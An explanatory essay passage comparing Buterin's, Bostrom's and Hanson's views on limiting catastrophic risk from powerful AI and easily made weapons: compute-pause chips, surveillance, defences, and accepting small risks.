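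He accepts that defences may not be ready in time for very powerful AI. To encourage caution, he would first impose legal liability for the harm AI systems cause, preferably on their users. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that stops them unless three international bodies all sign a weekly approval. The approval would apply to every device at once, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or army.

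This creates considerable central power, which Buterin distrusts, but it acts on machines and collects no information about what individuals do. Buterin calls both measures temporary. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today about five years later.

#### Does it matter that would-be destroyers are rare?

Very few people want to destroy civilisation, so nearly every alarm from mass surveillance would concern someone innocent. Bostrom's estimate of how many such people there are is also based on judgement rather than measurement. Hanson sees no trend towards more destructive small groups, and his post in Overcoming Bias quotes Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had not found a strong one either.

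Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the risk from an easily made weapon by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. The number could be anywhere from one to thousands acting separately.

Suppose there are 10,000 would-be destroyers, and the number needed to succeed is equally likely to fall in each of four ranges: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000. If the chance is also spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range, halving the number of destroyers removes 7.5 per cent of the risk (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4), and even a tenfold reduction removes only a quarter. The rarity of destroyers is therefore little comfort if a weapon would let a handful of people devastate civilisation. It is much more reassuring for weapons that do limited damage, which include every weapon a lone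 individual has used so far.

### When a project leaves no trace

The dispute is hardest when there is no material, purchase or machine to monitor. There are then four possible responses, and most writers favour a mixture.

Bostrom thinks watching people would be necessary if anyone could cause mass destruction with common materials. For less extreme cases, he proposes background checks for laboratory staff and better systems for whistleblowers. He thinks the background checks could provide a few years to prepare other defences, while a dangerous technique still requires a particular kind of expertise.

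*Restricting the knowledge or the tool* has to happen before a method or model is public. Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because a smaller or more efficient method would remove one of the main obstacles to making a bomb. Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research for a similar reason. But Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best.

*Strengthening defences* is Buterin's main recommendation, and Bostrom also supports it. Both want better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better air filtration, which would help against natural diseases even if nobody ever made a biological weapon. These measures are therefore worth paying for even if we don't know how many plotters there are. Software repairs have the same advantage. But there may be no adequate defence against a nuclear explosion in a city.

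Every free country already accepts some risk. Police could prevent more murders by putting cameras in every home, but hardly anyone wants them to. Hanson's doubts support living with a small risk until there is better evidence that individuals are becoming more destructive, though he does not recommend ignoring extreme dangers and wants governments to become more capable in general.

The choice depends mainly on how much damage one successful attack could do and whether anything could limit that damage. For malware aimed at common computers, it is best to fix the software and accept that some attacks will succeed. A dangerous biological virus justifies spending heavily on clean air and vaccines, and screening DNA orders for as long as people need to place them to build the virus.

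Bostrom's glass-and-battery bomb is the one case where all four responses look bad. Accepting the risk means losing cities. Surveillance is perhaps the only response with any chance of preventing that, but recognising the work in time would be hard. The more likely such a discovery seems, the stronger the reason to start building a surveillance system now, but building one would risk a permanent dictatorship to guard against a weapon that may never exist.
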